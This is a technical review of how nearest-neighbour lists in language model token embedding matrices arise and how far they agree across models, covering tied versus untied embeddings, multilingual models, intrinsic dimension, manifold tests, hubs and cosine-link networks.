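In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) trained a small network to multiply pairs of numbers. Early in training, the rows for 3, 6 and 12 formed one cluster, 5, 10 and 20 another, and 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 a third. Numbers that differ by a factor of two have many products in common, so the network placed 3 closer to 12 than to 4, even though 4 is closer in size.

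Whether "used alike" amounts to "similar in meaning" depends on what counts as meaning. *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings* (2021) points out that the distributional hypothesis is notoriously vague on this, and that the analyst supplies the concept of meaning. Similar use is at least a reasonable clue to the meaning of a whole word, but it is a poorer clue for a fragment, because a fragment's next token is often just the rest of the word.

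### Why input and output lists differ

Under the two update rules, a token's input row depends mainly on what comes after the token and its output row on what comes before it, so the token can have different neighbours in the two matrices of an untied model.

The tokens " a" and " an" follow much the same words, such as " is" and " with", but " an" comes before vowel sounds and " a" before consonant sounds. Their output rows should therefore be more alike than their input rows. The input rows of " The" and " the" should be more alike than their output rows, because the same nouns and adjectives follow both tokens, but " The" usually starts a sentence while " the" often follows a preposition. These predictions come from the update rules, and the layers of a real model could weaken them. They suggest that input lists are better for finding tokens that affect the following text in the same way,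 and output lists for finding tokens that could follow the same text.

The input matrix also keeps more of its random starting values than the output matrix does. Lopardo and colleagues tracked both matrices through the training of an untied OLMo-1B. After 20,000 steps, the average cosine between a token's current row and its starting row was 0.87 in the input matrix and 0.56 in the output matrix. For Pythia-1B at the end of training, the averages were 0.32 and 0.21, respectively. The random part differs from token to token, so it lowers the cosine between tokens that are used in similar ways, and this effect should be largest for rare tokens.

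### What tying does to a list

In a tied model, both rules act on the same row. Yao and Xu add them together, which gives

change in row of s ≈ r · Σ [P(t comes after s) + P(t comes before s)] · (row of t)

Yao and Xu tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a tied model, using their five Pile subsets combined as a stand-in for its training text. The summed distributions reproduced the main blocks of similar tokens in the model's matrix, and the digits 0 to 9 fell into numerical order in both. They warn that this may not work for other models, because the result depends on the starting weights and the real training data.

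The formula also implies that in a tied model, unlike an untied one, each row moves towards the rows of the tokens next to it in the text, so the rows for " New" and " York" should move directly towards each other. A tied model's neighbour lists could therefore include some tokens that occur together as well as tokens that are used alike, although the remainder terms may counteract this.

The formula gives the two distributions equal weight, but in practice the output updates dominate, supplying about 70 per cent of the early learning signal in the tied OLMo-1B. Lopardo and colleagues found that the tied Qwen3-4B shares 71 per cent of its ten nearest neighbours with the output matrix of the untied Qwen3-8B, and 37 per cent with the 8B model's input matrix. A neighbour list from a tied matrix should therefore depend more on what comes before a token than on what comes after it.

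To test whether the stronger output signal causes this bias, Lopardo and colleagues trained another tied OLMo-1B with the input signal multiplied by five. After 10,000 steps, the tied matrix's average cosine with an untied input matrix, measured after aligning the two, was 0.222, compared with 0.216 without the multiplication. Its cosine with the output matrix was 0.369, compared with 0.384. Both differences are in the predicted direction, but they are very small and come from single training runs. If the early 70–30 split in favour of the output signal still held, the multiplication would have raised the input signal's share to about two thirds, yet the matrix still resembled the output matrix far more. Signal size therefore seems to explain only part of the bias. Another part may be that only the output updates reach every row at every step.

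*Kronecker Embeddings* found clusters of typographically similar tokens in both tied and untied models, so tying does not explain everything that looks odd in a neighbour list.

### What next-token statistics leave out

The tokens on either side are only a small part of a token's context. Many of the same words can directly follow " doctor" and " plumber", such as " who" and " said", but the surrounding paragraphs are about different things. Learning this difference helps a model predict later text, because " doctor" makes " hospital" more likely several sentences later. The 2025 derivation leaves out self-attention, the part of the model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so it cannot account for such effects.

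*Context Staircase* extends the derivation to later tokens. When the model predicts one of these, self-attention can draw on the row for " doctor" from many positions back, so training on that prediction also changes the row. Tokens that receive more attention get larger updates. Yao and colleagues predict that rows first reflect next-token statistics, then wider context as the weights grow.

They tested this while training a model with 0.7 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens. For the 200 most frequent tokens, they measured the correlation between the cosines between input rows and the cosines between next-token distributions. It rose quickly from near zero to a peak early in training, then gradually fell to a stable level above zero. Next-token statistics therefore still partly explain the trained model's neighbours, but less well than they did at the peak.

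Yao and colleagues then used a richer statistic, which records the next token together with the other tokens that appeared earlier in the text. It let them predict the cosines between input rows with low error for most of training, even for tokens they had not used to fit the prediction. This result is not directly comparable with the next-token one, because they refitted the richer prediction at every checkpoint, while the next-token comparison has nothing to fit. The sample of two hundred very common tokens is also narrow, and much of it is probably function words and punctuation.

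Im and colleagues found a similar progression in Pythia-1.4B, although they measured the outputs of its layers rather than its static vectors. Early in training, these outputs closely matched a combination of next-token and wider context statistics computed from web text. The match later weakened, starting in the earliest layers.

The starting weights also matter. In arithmetic experiments, Yao and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could produce a substantially different arrangement of the rows.

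## Whether different models give a token the same neighbours

If a random seed alone can rearrange the rows, two separately trained models could give the same token quite different neighbours. We can't check this by comparing their vectors directly, because each model's axes are arbitrary. Lopardo and colleagues compared each token's row in the tied OLMo-1B with its row in the output matrix of the untied version and found an average cosine of 0.01. After they rotated one matrix to best fit the other, the average rose to 0.67. Rotation doesn't change any neighbour list, so two models can have similar lists even when their vectors look unrelated.

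### Translations in mT5, related words in XLM-R

Neighbour lists can differ widely between two multilingual models. *Hyperpolyglot LLMs* (Wen-Yi and Mimno, 2023) compared the input matrices of Meta's XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R) and Google's mT5. Both models have vocabularies of about 250,000 tokens and cover around 100 languages. Most of the results came from the XL versions, which have 3.5 billion parameters for XLM-R and 3.7 billion for mT5.

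Wen-Yi and Mimno sorted tokens by type of character instead of by language, because a token such as "war" can be an English noun or a German verb. Each writing system, such as Latin, Cyrillic or Hangul, is a class, and punctuation, numbers and symbols have their own classes. They assigned each token to the class of most of its characters, so "doesn't" counts as Latin. For a random 1 per cent of tokens, they then counted the classes among each token's 50 nearest neighbours. The neighbours covered an average of 7.61 classes in mT5-XL and 1.64 in XLM-R-XL.

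The lists themselves show what lies behind these averages. Here are some of the top 20 neighbours for four tokens:

| Token | XLM-R-XL | mT5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| "Comment" | Comments, Review, Blog, Update, Video | Comments, Kommentar (Swedish), Commentaire (French), Коментар (Bulgarian), omentário |
| "Nike" | Adidas, Sony, BMW, Puma, Mike, 55 | Adidas, ナイキ ("Nike" in Japanese), Reebok, Puma, SICS, sneaker |
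| "när" (Swedish for "when") | då ("then"), två ("two"), första ("first"), människor ("people") | når (Danish), cuando (Spanish), quand (French), near |
| "アメリカ" (Japanese for "America") | イギリス ("England"), フランス ("France"), 미국 ("USA" in Korean) | 미국, Америка (Macedonian), America, meerika |

A token's neighbours in mT5 are often translations of it, while its neighbours in XLM-R are mostly related words in the same language. For "Nike", the XLM-R list includes many kinds of brands, such as cars and electronics, along with "Mike", which is similar only in spelling. The mT5 list is limited to sportswear and the brand's name in Japanese, Arabic and Korean. For "när", many of the XLM-R neighbours have little in common with it except being frequent Swedish words.

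Counting character classes understates how multilingual the mT5 lists are. The neighbours of "Comment" come from at least seven languages, but all the words except the Bulgarian one use the Latin alphabet.

Several of the mT5 neighbours are fragments. "omentário" is the Portuguese "comentário" without its first letter, "SICS" is presumably the end of "ASICS", and "meerika" looks like the Estonian "Ameerika". Each has lost so little that it still identifies one word, so it can behave like a translation. Other fragments are harder to explain, such as "irklich" in the list for the Malay "miliki" ("possess"). It apparently comes from the German "wirklich" ("really"), which has no obvious connection in meaning to "miliki".

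Even in mT5, the vectors contain much information about script. Wen-Yi and Mimno trained a linear classifier for each class, using equal numbers of tokens from inside and outside it, so that guessing would be right half the time. On tokens held back from training, the classifiers averaged 93.3 per cent accuracy for mT5-XL and 99.2 per cent for XLM-R-XL. Neighbour lists can still mix scripts, because a classifier can rely on a direction in which scripts differ consistently but only slightly, and such a direction adds little to the cosine similarity between two tokens.

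The mixing also varies within mT5. Japanese writers often use katakana for words of foreign origin and hiragana for native ones. Katakana tokens have neighbours from many scripts, most often Latin, while hiragana tokens have mainly hiragana neighbours. Token frequency affects much else in these matrices, but it does not seem to matter here. Wen-Yi and Mimno estimated frequencies from a sample of mT5's training text and found no correlation between a token's frequency and the number of classes among its neighbours.

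### How many neighbours models share

Wen-Yi and Mimno compared whole matrices using the roughly 45,000 tokens that mT5, XLM-R and the multilingual model BLOOM have in common. They found each token's 100 nearest neighbours within this shared set and counted how many appeared in the lists of both models being compared. XLM-R-XL and the larger XLM-R-XXL share about 60 of 100 on average. Different sizes of mT5 share 20 to 30. The 1.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM shares only 5 to 10 with the other models, and the 3-billion-parameter version shares 15 to 20.

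Two random lists of 100 tokens drawn from 45,000 would share about 0.2 tokens on average (100 × 100 / 45,000), so even the lowest overlap is more than 20 times the chance level. But most neighbours differ in every comparison except those within the XLM-R family, even between models in the mT5 family.

Some disagreement is unavoidable. The three word2vec runs, which differed only in their random starting values, shared just seven of the ten neighbours of "zucchini". That is one word in a different kind of model, but it suggests that an overlap of 60 in 100 may not be far below what two training runs can reach.

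Wen-Yi and Mimno also used canonical angles, which measure how closely two matrices match apart from rotation. A perfect match scores 1. XLM-R models scored 0.99 with each other, mT5 models scored 0.95 to 0.97, and comparisons with a random matrix stayed below 0.3. These scores make the models look far more alike than the neighbour counts do, but they depend on a single best-matching direction in each matrix. An offset shared by all tokens would be enough to produce a high score, because it gives them nearly the same value along one direction. Neighbour overlap is therefore the better guide to whether the lists agree.

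### Why mT5 and XLM-R differ

Wen-Yi and Mimno could not identify the cause, because the two families differ in architecture, training method and training text, and separating these would require training new models. The translations among mT5's neighbours are surprising because neither family was trained on translated sentence pairs. If tokens become neighbours because they occur in similar contexts, "när" should be close to other Swedish words, since its context is nearly always Swedish. XLM-R fits this expectation. In mT5, names, numbers and punctuation marks that appear in many languages might link the contexts of translated words, but XLM-R's training text has such links too.

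One possible reason for the difference is tying, which means using the same matrix for input and output embeddings. *Rethinking embedding coupling in pre-trained language models* (Chung, Févry et al., 2020) lists XLM-R among the tied models, whereas mT5 is untied. Two tokens with the same output row get the same score in every sentence, apart from any fixed bias per token. A tied model must therefore keep the rows for "när" and "when" apart to fill a gap in a Swedish text with the Swedish word. An untied model needs this separation only in its output matrix, so the input rows of translations can be close.

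The available evidence is inconclusive. Chung and colleagues trained tied and untied versions of multilingual BERT, which, like XLM-R, learns by filling in hidden words. They compared similarities between vectors with human ratings of English word pairs. The untied model's input rows matched the ratings about as well as the tied model's rows did. Its output rows did worse, with a correlation of 0.28 on the MEN benchmark against 0.39 for the input rows. Press and Wolf found the reverse in a small recurrent network. None of these ratings covers translations.

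Another of their experiments fits the tying explanation better. They widened the output matrix of an untied model without changing the input matrix, then matched English sentences with German ones by nearest neighbour in the hidden states. Accuracy rose with the width of the output matrix, and the layers became less specific to one language. The output matrix can therefore affect how far a model separates languages in its hidden states, but this result does not cover static vectors.

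Later work has looked at other causes, also mostly in hidden states. *Benchmarking Cross-Lingual Semantic Alignment in Multilingual Embeddings* (2026) attributes differences in how well models match translated sentences to the training objective rather than the architecture. LaBSE, which was trained on translation pairs, scored 0.70 on the paper's alignment measure, and XLM-R scored 0.45. The lack of translation pairs may explain XLM-R's result, but not mT5's, since mT5 had none either. The tokenizer could matter too. In *Alignment without Transfer* (2026), changing the tokenizer generally made models settle on their final prediction 0.2 to 2 layers earlier.

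XLM-R relates translations to each other, but apparently not in its input matrix. *Multilingual Transformer Encoders* (2022) reports that lower layers match translated words less well than deeper ones in all the models it covers, and that the models differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. *Combining Static and Contextualised Multilingual Embeddings* (2022) distils one vector per word from XLM-R's outputs for sentences in 40 languages. The vectors of translations were partly aligned even before any alignment step. A neighbour list without translations therefore does not show that the model treats languages separately.

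### Rebuilding a token from its neighbours

For models that share a tokenizer, a comparison can use the whole vocabulary and more than the names on each list. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, did this for GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, each in several sizes. They used locally linear embedding, a method that rebuilds each vector as a weighted sum of its nearest neighbours. For a token with vector e and neighbours e₁ to e_k, it chooses the weights w₁ to w_k that minimise

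|e − (w₁e₁ + … + w_k e_k)|², with w₁ + … + w_k = 1

Suppose " Monday" has the vector (1, 1) and two neighbours, " Tuesday" at (2, 1) and " Sunday" at (0, 2). Because the weights must add to 1, the weighted sum lies on the line through the two neighbours. The point on that line closest to " Monday" is (1.2, 1.4), which is 0.6 times " Tuesday" plus 0.4 times " Sunday". Once the method has chosen the neighbours, rotating all three vectors, scaling them by the same factor or adding the same offset to each doesn't change the weights.

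Lee and colleagues wrote each token's weights as a row with one entry per vocabulary token and zeros for all tokens outside its ten nearest neighbours. These rows have the same number of entries in every model that uses the tokenizer, even when the embedding vectors don't, so cosine can measure their similarity. If a second model's weights for " Monday" were 0.5 on " Tuesday" and 0.5 on " Friday", the cosine would be 0.3 / (0.72 × 0.71), or about 0.59. If all ten weights were equal in both models, the cosine would be the fraction of neighbours that the models share. A high cosine therefore requires similar lists as well as similar weights.

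For most tokens, the weights were very similar across the Llama 3 output matrices, and the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 input matrices showed the same trend. Lee and colleagues plotted the scores without giving averages, so it is unclear how many neighbours a typical token keeps from one model to the next. Some tokens scored zero, and Lee and colleagues suggest that these may be under-trained, with vectors still close to their random starting values.

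For 20,000 random tokens, they also computed the cosine between every pair in each model and correlated these cosines across models. Most pairs of models in the same family had high correlations. The exceptions were the Gemma 2 models, which agreed poorly with each other, and the untied Llama 3 models (8B, 11B-Vision and 70B), which agreed well in their output matrices but poorly in their input matrices.

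The second exception can be consistent with the similar weights in the input matrices because the two measures depend on different pairs. Twenty thousand tokens form about 200 million pairs, of which at most 200,000, or one in a thousand, link a token to one of its ten nearest neighbours. Nearly all the rest are pairs of unrelated tokens. Input matrices retain more of their random starting values than output matrices do, so their cosines for unrelated pairs may be mostly noise even when the closest neighbours agree between models. The correlation can also be inflated if the same tokens lie close to a large shared offset in both models, which raises their cosines with nearly every other token.

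Correlations between Llama 3's base and instruction-tuned versions were near 1. Instruction tuning starts from the base model's weights, so this shows only that the extra training hardly changed the vectors. A small model whose vectors came from a larger one would correlate highly with it for a similar reason.

### Which tokens have coherent neighbourhoods

Lee and colleagues also wanted to know how many directions a token's neighbourhood spreads into, which they call its intrinsic dimension. They took the 1,200 nearest neighbours and used principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, then the next greatest at right angles to it, and so on. The intrinsic dimension is the number of directions needed to cover 95 per cent of the variation. A random sample of tokens from GPT-2 medium included these:

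| Token | Intrinsic dimension | Some of its nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| "56" | 508 | 57, 58, 54, 55 |
| "police" | 577 | Police, cops, Officers, NYPD |
| "2018" | 588 | 2019, 2017, 2020, 2021 |
| "Nissan" | 599 | Mazda, Hyundai, Toyota, Honda |
| Random vector | 605 on average | ranch, aval, neighb, Station |
| "Z" | 616 | ze, zag, zig, zipper |
| "conspiring" | 619 | plotting, suspic, challeng, theless |
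| "acial" | 626 | racial, acebook, aces, mathemat |
| "oit" | 635 | Ire, mathemat, yip, theless |

Numbers, years, car makers and police forces have low values and coherent lists. At higher values, the neighbours share letters rather than meaning, and most of the entries for "oit" have no visible connection to it. The tokens with the three highest values are all fragments, but the whole word "conspiring" also has mostly fragments as neighbours. Fragments also appear at the low end, where "But", at 569, has "unden" and "challeng" as neighbours alongside "However" and "nevertheless".

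This pattern is suggestive, but it comes from a small sample that Lee and colleagues judged by eye. The measure also uses far more neighbours than a printed list shows. GPT-2's vocabulary has many numbers to fill the neighbourhood of "56", but no vocabulary has 1,200 car makers, so the dimension of "Nissan" must depend mostly on tokens outside its top ten.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the vectors lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the 1,024 numbers in each GPT-2 medium vector. Their baseline weakens this conclusion, because a cloud of random points had an intrinsic dimension of 611, within the range of 508 to 635 for the tokens in the table. The results better support comparisons between tokens. For 500 random tokens, intrinsic dimensions correlated well across the GPT-2 models and across the Llama 3 models, though again not across the Gemma 2 models.

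### Irregular neighbourhoods

Neighbour lists would be easier to interpret if token embeddings lay on a surface of fixed dimension, because the number of neighbours would then grow predictably with distance from any token. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests whether they do. A manifold is a space that looks flat from close up, as the surface of the Earth does. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by four, and in d dimensions doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2^d. Plotting the number of tokens within a given distance of a chosen token against that distance, both on logarithmic scales, should therefore give a straight line whose slope is the dimension.

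Robinson and colleagues also allowed for a looser structure called a fibre bundle. A long, narrow strip of paper is a simple case. A small circle on the strip can grow in two directions until it reaches the edges. After that it can grow only along the strip, so the slope falls from two towards one. In a fibre bundle, the slope can fall with distance but never rise. A rise means the count suddenly grows faster, as it would if a token in a sparse region had a dense cluster some distance away.

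They applied the test to the input matrices of four models and rejected the manifold assumption for any token with a p-value below 0.001. The last column below gives the number of tokens that would fall below this threshold by chance if every neighbourhood were regular and the p-values were not corrected for the number of tokens.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens rejecting a manifold | Expected by luck |
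|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 |

Robinson and colleagues say that their p-values account for multiple testing. If so, chance should produce hardly any rejections. But the total numbers of rejections are so close to the last column that the weaker cases call for caution. The strongest cases are hard to dismiss. In GPT-2, for example, " Xan" has a p-value of about 3 in 100 million, which would be very unlikely to occur by chance even among 50,257 tokens. Only 23 tokens across the four models also failed the fibre bundle test, 19 of them in GPT-2.

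Many of the irregular tokens are fragments or can only begin a word, such as " perpet", " subsequ" and "aunder" in GPT-2. Robinson and colleagues see this as a pattern, and suggest that words with several meanings or grammatical roles, such as " affect", may also cause irregularities. In GPT-2, 45 of the 68 rejected tokens can only begin a word. But vocabularies contain many fragments and word beginnings, so we can't tell whether this share is unusually high without knowing the share for the whole vocabulary.

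The variation in dimension affects far more tokens than the rejections do. The estimated dimension close to a GPT-2 token is below 20 for a quarter of the vocabulary and above 531 for another quarter. *The structure of the token space for large language models* (Robinson, Dey and Sweet, 2024) had described the token space as a set of smooth pieces with different dimensions. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that some neighbourhoods are more spread out than others, but not their idea of a single low-dimensional surface. One token's tenth neighbour may therefore belong to a tight group, while another token's tenth neighbour may be one of many tokens at almost the same distance.

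The irregular tokens also differ between models. Robinson and colleagues describe Llemma and Mistral as having identical token sets, yet the two models' lists of rejected tokens share no Latin-script word or fragment. This would be expected if most of the weaker rejections are due to chance. If they are real, a shared vocabulary is not enough to produce the same local structure. Robinson and colleagues predict that prompts containing irregular tokens will get less stable answers, but they argue for this mathematically and did not test it on model outputs.

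### What could make models agree

When two models give a token the same neighbours, the list is probably not an accident of one training run, but the shared neighbours may not reflect the token's meaning. Models in one family use the same tokenizer, so they have the same word fragments, and each fragment has much the same continuations in any large body of English. Similar next-token statistics could therefore give " immedi" the same neighbours in every model without any of them representing a meaning for it. Models can just as easily agree on spelling variants. *Kronecker Embeddings* found that other forms of "run", such as "Run" and " run", rank near the top of the neighbour list for "run" in models with different tokenizers from several organisations.

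However, models that share a tokenizer or training text don't always agree. The Gemma 2 models share a tokenizer, but their cosines are poorly correlated. GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B were both trained on the Pile, yet their lists overlap far less than those of the tied and untied OLMo-1B, which were trained on different versions of one dataset. Lee and colleagues had no information about their models' training data and only assumed that it overlapped heavily within each family, so they could not estimate the effect of that overlap.

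The similarity between two models' token vectors can also be used to transfer steering vectors, which shift a model's behaviour when added to its hidden states. Lee and colleagues used 100,000 tokens to fit a linear map between two models' output matrices, then applied the map to steering vectors. In most cases, a transferred vector had a similar effect to one made for the receiving model. A vector for preferring immediate rewards, moved from the 8-billion to the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, had "simpler" and "immediate" among its nearest tokens. Each transfer was between models of the same family, which shared a tokenizer.

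Comparing models trained on different languages is a stronger test, because they can't have learned the same arrangement from the same sentences. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models each trained on a single language. A rotation could recover one model's hidden states from another's, and inserting a rotated English state into a German model changed its answer to a factual question in 85 per cent of cases. The paper's explanation is that the structure of language and of the world it describes can lead separate models to similar representations. This makes shared meaning a more plausible source of agreement, but the evidence comes from hidden states, where the model has already used context to combine fragments into words. A comparable test for static vectors would compare neighbour lists for whole words, with spelling variants removed, in models that share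 neither a tokenizer nor training text.

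## What the closest pairs are in recent open models

A few printed lists cannot show how much of a vocabulary's closeness comes from spelling variants. Two single-author preprints examined the closest pairs across whole vocabularies. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) turned the vocabularies of six open models into networks, and *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) compared the cosines in 45 models.

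### Turning cosines into a network

Hu links two tokens when the cosine between their rows in the input matrix exceeds a threshold. A token in this network can have hundreds of links or none, whereas a list of ten neighbours always has ten entries. The six models are Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and three distilled models, which DeepSeek made by further training existing Llama and Qwen models on text written by its own reasoning model, R1. They have 7 to 21 billion parameters and vocabularies of about 128,000 to 201,000 tokens.

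No threshold is inherently correct, so Hu chose one by counting links. In the toy table of four tokens from the first section, a threshold of 0.9 leaves one link, between " cat" and " cats" (0.98). Lowering it to 0.79 adds a link between " cat" and " dog" (0.80). Two links among four tokens give an average of one link per token, because each link counts for both of its tokens. The tokens " cats", " cat" and " dog" now form a cluster, meaning that links connect each of them to the others, directly or through another token. The token " the" has no links.

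An average of one link per token is a natural reference point because one large cluster appears in a random graph once the average passes one. Hu found the threshold that gives this average in each model, then used a slightly lower one, at which tokens have 1.4 to 2.6 links on average. But in the token networks, the largest cluster covered half the tokens only when the average reached 6 to 11 links, compared with 1.4 in a random graph.

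Many of these links are weak. Qwen3-8B averages 2.62 links per token at Hu's threshold, but Jia and colleagues counted only 0.4 neighbours per token with a cosine above 0.3 in the same model, so Hu's threshold must be below 0.3. That is still well above the chance level of about 0.08.

Hu compared each network with two random ones. For the first, Hu drew new vectors from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance (how far the vectors spread in each direction) as the model's own vectors. The new vectors have the same shared offset and overall shape, but no relation between particular tokens. For the second, Hu shuffled each column of the embedding matrix separately, so each coordinate kept its values but they belonged to random tokens. Hu set the thresholds so that the random networks had as many links as the real one.

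### Hubs

In all six models, a few tokens have very many links and most have few or none. The share of tokens with k links falls roughly as k^(−2.19), so tokens with twice as many links are about 4.6 times rarer. The Gaussian vectors produced a comparable pattern, so it is not evidence of learning, even though networks of words that occur together in text have a similar one.

In every model, at least 99 of the 100 most connected tokens contain no letters or digits. These are closing brackets, semicolons and quotation marks joined to line breaks, like the ends of lines in program code. They may have become similar because they all come just before a new line, but Hu did not test this explanation.

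Hubs, the points that appear in very many neighbour lists, also arise in random data. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) drew 10,000 random points and counted how often each appeared in the others' lists of five nearest neighbours. In three dimensions, the counts were spread almost symmetrically around their average, which is always five. In 100 dimensions, a few points appeared in a great many lists and most others in very few. For normally distributed points compared by Euclidean distance, the skewness of the counts, which is zero for a symmetric distribution, rose from 0.12 in three dimensions to 19.2 in 100.

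The hubs were the points closest to the mean of the data. In 100 dimensions, a typical point from a standard bell curve lies at a distance of about 10 from the mean, and its squared distance to the other points averages 200. A point two standard deviations closer to the mean lies at about 8.6, and its squared distance to the others averages 174, so it is closer than usual to nearly every point. Because no point in 100 dimensions has very close neighbours and all the distances are similar, this small difference puts the central point into many neighbour lists. The same difference has little effect in three dimensions, where most points have neighbours right beside them.

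Radovanović and colleagues found an exception when they used cosine similarity on Gaussian data centred on zero. There were no hubs, because no direction in such data is more central than any other. Trained token vectors, however, share an offset and extend further in some directions than in others. A vector that points in a crowded direction is fairly close to many others. Hu's Gaussian vectors keep both properties, which probably explains why some of them also have so many links.

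A token can have many links in Hu's network without being a hub in neighbour lists. If several hundred punctuation tokens are all similar to each other, each has several hundred links, but none of them need be among the ten nearest neighbours of an ordinary word. Radovanović and colleagues point out that hubs in their sense do not occur in graphs that link every pair of random points within a fixed distance of each other.

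Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) provide better evidence about the lists themselves in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*. They listed the ten nearest neighbours of every token in the output matrices of five models, and counted a token as a hub if it appeared in at least 100 lists, ten times the average. The table gives their results for a distance that ranks neighbours in the same order as cosine. The last column is the share of all places in the lists that hubs fill, calculated from the number of hubs and the average number of lists they appear in.

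| Model | Hubs | Lists containing the top hub | Share of all list places taken by hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 153 | under 0.1% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 213 | 480 | 8% |
| OPT-6.7B | 131 | 17,868 | 17% |
| Mistral-7B | 42 | 5,908 | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B | 157 | 9,633 | 23% |

In Llama 3 8B, 157 of the 128,256 tokens take up more than a fifth of all places in the neighbour lists. Its top hubs, the tokens that appear in the most lists, include pieces of code that end in line breaks. OPT's include its padding token and the placeholder "madeupword0000". In Pythia, the top five include the fragments "neighb" and "disappe", along with line breaks followed by long runs of spaces. Nielsen and colleagues found no clear relation between a token's frequency and the number of lists it appears in.

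These hubs are different from the tokens that the models often predict. Nielsen and colleagues also collected the ten most likely next tokens for 50,000 short passages from each of three collections of text. The tokens that appeared most often in these predictions were common ones such as "the", "and" and the comma, and they were often correct. On one collection, Pythia was right 39 per cent of the time when its top prediction was one of these common tokens and 28 per cent of the time otherwise. The odd hubs therefore come from comparing token vectors with each other, which the model does not do when it predicts.

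A hub in a neighbour list is weak evidence about the token at the head of the list, because the hub appears in thousands of other lists too. Counting how many lists each neighbour appears in is an easy check for hubs, though the OLMo result shows that it is hardly necessary for some matrices.

### How many links join surface variants

Hu counted two tokens as surface variants if their strings differed only in capitalisation or in surrounding spaces and line breaks. By this rule, " cat", "Cat" and "CAT" are variants of each other, but "cats" is not. Between 26 and 42 per cent of the links join variants. Excluding the largest cluster, 34 to 45 per cent of clusters consist only of variants of one string.

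A single common word can account for several of these links. If "cat", " cat", "Cat" and " Cat" are all similar, they form six pairs. Some links join punctuation marks, because a closing bracket followed by a line break counts as a variant of the bracket alone. But the rule leaves out plurals and other endings, so the share of links between tokens with similar spelling is probably higher than these figures.

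Changing a token's capitalisation tends to affect its meaning less than adding a leading space. *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (2024) reports that upper-case and lower-case versions of a token are generally very close in meaning. In its sample of 100 random pairs that differed only in a leading space, 53 had highly similar meanings. In roughly half of the remaining pairs, the two tokens occurred in clearly different contexts. For example, " he" is a pronoun, while "he" can also be part of "breathe". The rest were very short fragments whose meaning was hard to determine. A nearest-neighbour pair that differs only in a leading space can therefore match a word with a fragment that happens to have the same letters.

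Variants are not always close to each other. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Chai and colleagues in which tokens that differed only in capitals had unrelated representations. This finding and Hu's can both hold, because Hu measured how many links join variants rather than how many pairs of variants are linked. Variants could make up a third of all links even if many pairs of variants had low cosines.

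### The clusters that remain

The trained vectors differ most clearly from the random ones in the size of their largest cluster, which contains 2 to 13 per cent of all tokens. The largest cluster contains 17 to 55 per cent of tokens for the Gaussian vectors and 36 to 83 per cent for the shuffled ones. About the same share of tokens has at least one link in each case, so the linked tokens in the trained models form many small clusters instead of the one big cluster found in the random networks.

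Surface variants alone could produce this result, since every word with several spellings can form a small cluster. Hu tested this by merging all variants of a string into a single point. In a separate test, Hu removed punctuation by keeping only tokens that contain a letter.

| Tokens in the network | Largest cluster, trained models | Largest cluster, Gaussian vectors |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 2–13% | 17–55% |
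| Only tokens with a letter | 1.9–8.7% | 11–35% |
| All tokens, variants merged | 2.9–11.9% | 22–63% |

The ranges for trained and Gaussian vectors do not overlap in any row, so neither variants nor punctuation can fully explain the small clusters. A Gaussian distribution reproduces only the mean and overall spread of the vectors, so something else must have brought particular groups of tokens together. Training on tokens that occur in similar contexts would have this effect, and such groups exist in at least one model, such as the car makers near "Nissan". But Hu does not establish what the remaining clusters encode. They could also contain many words that differ only in an ending, such as "cat" and "cats", because the merging rule leaves these separate.

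The six models also contain only about four separately learned embedding matrices, because two pairs share an origin and distillation changed the token vectors very little. Between Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek's distilled version of it, the average cosine between a token's old and new rows was 0.988. DeepSeek's version of Qwen3-8B and Qwen's own version started from the same base model, and the average cosine between their rows was 0.995. Hu also measured the total change to each matrix as the Frobenius norm of the difference divided by that of the original, which was 0.14 for the Llama pair and 0.11 for the Qwen pair. Agreement between the two models in either pair is therefore not independent confirmation of a result.

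### The links and the text a model writes

Hu then tested whether consecutive tokens in a model's output tend to have these links. Each of the six models continued nine prompts about metallic glasses, machine learning and films, and Hu measured the share of consecutive token pairs that were linked, excluding immediate repeats. The share ranged from 0.07 per cent in gpt-oss-20B to 9.1 per cent in Qwen3-8B. In five of the models, it was lower than when Hu shuffled the same tokens. Qwen3-8B was the exception because it repeated lists of titles in two of the runs about films.

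This result fits the view that neighbours are tokens used in similar places. Tokens that can replace each other, such as " cat" and " dog", rarely appear next to each other. In gpt-oss-20B, tokens within one text were still about 400 times as likely to be linked to each other as random tokens from the vocabulary, and in the other models they were 1,900 to 4,900 times as likely. This is partly because the texts reused the same highly connected punctuation.

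In another experiment, Hu removed most of the links from Qwen3-8B to see whether its output changed. Hu rotated every row of the input matrix by about 8 degrees without changing its length, so that its cosine with the original row was 0.99. The rotation was away from the row's linked neighbours in one version and in a random direction in the other.

A turn of 8 degrees is small, but it can nearly eliminate a weak similarity if two tokens each turn that far away from each other. Two tokens with a cosine of 0.3 start about 73 degrees apart and end 89 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.02. A pair with a cosine of 0.8 starts 37 degrees apart and still has a cosine of 0.6 afterwards. Random turns of this size hardly change the angle between two tokens, because each token's row has thousands of other directions to turn in.

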